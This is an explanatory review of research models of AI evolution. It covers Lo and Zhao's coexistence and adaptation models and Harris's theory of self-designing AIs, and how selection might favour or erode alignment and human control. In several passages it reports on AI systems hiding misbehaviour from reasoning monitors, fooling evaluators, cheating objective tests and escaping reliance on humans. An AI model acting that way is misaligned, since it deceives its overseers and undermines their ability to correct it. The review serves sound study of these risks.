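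More accurate evaluation removes much of this problem. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems, compliance would win under any penalty above about 11%. The result also depends on pretence always working, because harsh penalties would hurt pretenders too if evaluators caught some of them. However, Lo and Zhao cite some evidence for the danger from a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

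Alignment that depends on penalties may not last once the penalties end. If people lose control over which systems multiply and then restore them indiscriminately, a fully aligned lineage loses ground to a self-directed one in every normal generation. With a 5% disadvantage in each AI generation and 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned lineage's size relative to its rival would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

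The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. In one set of simulations, people kept restoring mainly helpful systems after they had lost control. The aligned share averaged at least 0.87 during the first human generation, but in one case it was declining toward 0.20, well below the third that humans needed. The simulated populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach their final levels.

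Keeping control also requires people who can manage without AI. Maintaining such skills takes effort and is useful only when AI fails. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that independence reduces people's reproduction by 30%, that helping reduces AI systems' earnings by 20% and that fully independent humans could impose a penalty of up to 50%. Selection among humans would then preserve enough independence to make compliance worthwhile for AI systems only if serious AI failures occurred in more than 12% of human generations. More reliable AI would therefore weaken human control, much as in the accounts of gradual disempowerment.

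### AI systems that design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, each lineage inherits a fixed tendency to help people, and no AI system redesigns itself. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, considers what happens when AI systems design their own descendants.

He starts from a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. For example, if half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so average fitness rises to 2.5 in one generation. This increase is not guaranteed when offspring differ from their parents, and an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common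 with itself.

Harris represents AI evolution as a branching tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on how the program works. Humans do not control which designs the programs propose, but they set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its successors receive.

In this model, average fitness can fall forever, because a program may be excellent at its job and bad at designing successors. A lineage's success depends on its lineage exponent, Harris's term for the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply each generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A's lineage triples once and then stops growing, so B's lineage overtakes it after three generations, when it has grown by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

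Harris finds that fitness does improve if every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any reachable program can attain or approach. Locked copies act as backups, so a bad redesign cannot destroy what earlier programs achieved. But they eventually make up nearly the whole population, so almost all of it stops improving.

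The upper limit on fitness matters because, without one, a new program can be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber everything else, including the backups of earlier programs. If a tenth of those offspring are locked copies and nearly all the rest are failures, almost 90% of the population may be useless at any given time, even while average fitness keeps rising.

High fitness is good for people only if they reward what they actually need. Harris shows that, with locking and limited fitness, the expected benefit to humans settles at the level associated with maximum fitness if there is a limit to how much harm one program can do. Without such a limit, a tiny share of bad programs can outweigh all the others. For example, if most programs bring one unit of benefit but one in a million does 10 million units of harm, the average benefit is about −9 units. An existential catastrophe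 could do enough harm to make average performance a poor guide to safety.

Deception creates another gap between fitness and benefit. If both real ability and fooling human evaluators add to a program's fitness, evolution selects for both. A program that gains 8 units of fitness from ability and 2 from deception will outgrow an equally able honest one. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than by human judgement.

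This would prevent AI systems from charming a human judge, but they can cheat on objective tests too, as Sakana's experiment and the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Such tests are also limited because, as Christiano described, much of what people want is hard to measure.

### Faster evolution towards the wrong target

Designing successors also changes how fast evolution goes. In a companion paper to their model of coexistence, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), the two economists compare three ways in which a population can adapt when its environment changes:

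- **Darwinian:** individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and selection spreads whichever behaviour works best.
- **Lamarckian:** individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they learned.
- **Agent-directed:** individuals also produce several variants of themselves, test them, keep the best and decide how many to try.

When learning works well enough, agent-directed adaptation is the fastest and Darwinian adaptation is the slowest. Selection alone can take an extremely long time if the best behaviour is rare at first, whereas individuals that learn can develop it themselves. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 about doubles it, but for hard problems the gain has an upper limit.

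Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a lineage is by the growth it loses. In their setting, an action *a* succeeds in a fraction *p* of generations and an action *b* succeeds in the rest, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest if a fraction *p* of its members choose *a*. If a fraction *f* do so instead, its average log growth is lower by

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

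With *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5, the loss is 0.082, or about 8% less growth per generation. After 50 generations the lineage is about 60 times smaller than it could have been.

The speed is harmful if the test that agents use to compare their variants is wrong. Suppose the test rewards variants for getting close to 0.9, although the best value is 0.7. A lineage that starts at 0.5 will score steadily better on the test, but at 0.9 it loses about 14% of its growth per generation, more than when it started. Trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though this may be very slow. This supports Lo and Zhao's recommendation that independent evaluation keep pace with AI development, because searching harder for variants that pass a flawed test does not reveal the flaw.

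### Where the models differ and what they leave out

In Harris's theory, humans never lose control of computing power, so it describes a breeder scenario in which the programs design their own offspring. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence covers the shift towards an ecosystem scenario, because its AI lineages can learn to survive without human help. It also includes a human population that can shrink or die out, which Harris's theory does not. However, no lineage in their model can invent a new way to get people to restore it, whereas Harris's theory allows for radically new programs.

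This last difference suggests that the model of coexistence may be too optimistic. The model includes systems that fool the evaluators who decide on their release, but Lo and Zhao assume that people can identify these systems later, when deciding which systems to restore. Harris's result on deception gives a reason to doubt this, because evolution would favour programs that could fool people at that stage too. With the same failure rate and cost as before and *hA*/*hH* = 0.2, a fall in targeting accuracy from 95% to 85% would cut the aligned share from 0.24 to about 0.03.

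The AI systems in these models do not think strategically, whereas a real system might foresee a failure and prepare for it, bargain with people, or influence the institutions that judge it. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and does not let them adjust their designs in response to what other systems or humans do. The models therefore cannot represent the contracts and threats that decide whether humans and AI keep the peace in Salib and Goldstein's work. In the model of coexistence, Harris also assumes a single equation for human population growth without explaining how AI activity would increase or reduce the population.

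The biggest gap is that Lo and Zhao have no record of the kind of failure their model depends on, one that would eliminate every copy nobody restored, so they cannot estimate how often it happens. Instead, they drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from broad, assumed ranges, with no self-repair and no rewards. Selection favoured enough alignment for humans in only 2.4% of them. Adding a 20% reward in normal times raised this to 36.4%. Without any reward, more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and human needs together raised it to 99.7%. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival. They are more useful for comparing policies, and suggest that regular rewards for helpful systems would promote alignment much more than repairs alone.

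Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the formal model, derive several of its results, search the literature and prepare drafts, which they then reviewed and edited. They take full responsibility for the paper. Readers can check the central formula with a few lines of calculus, but the longer proofs about two interacting populations deserve independent checking by human mathematicians.
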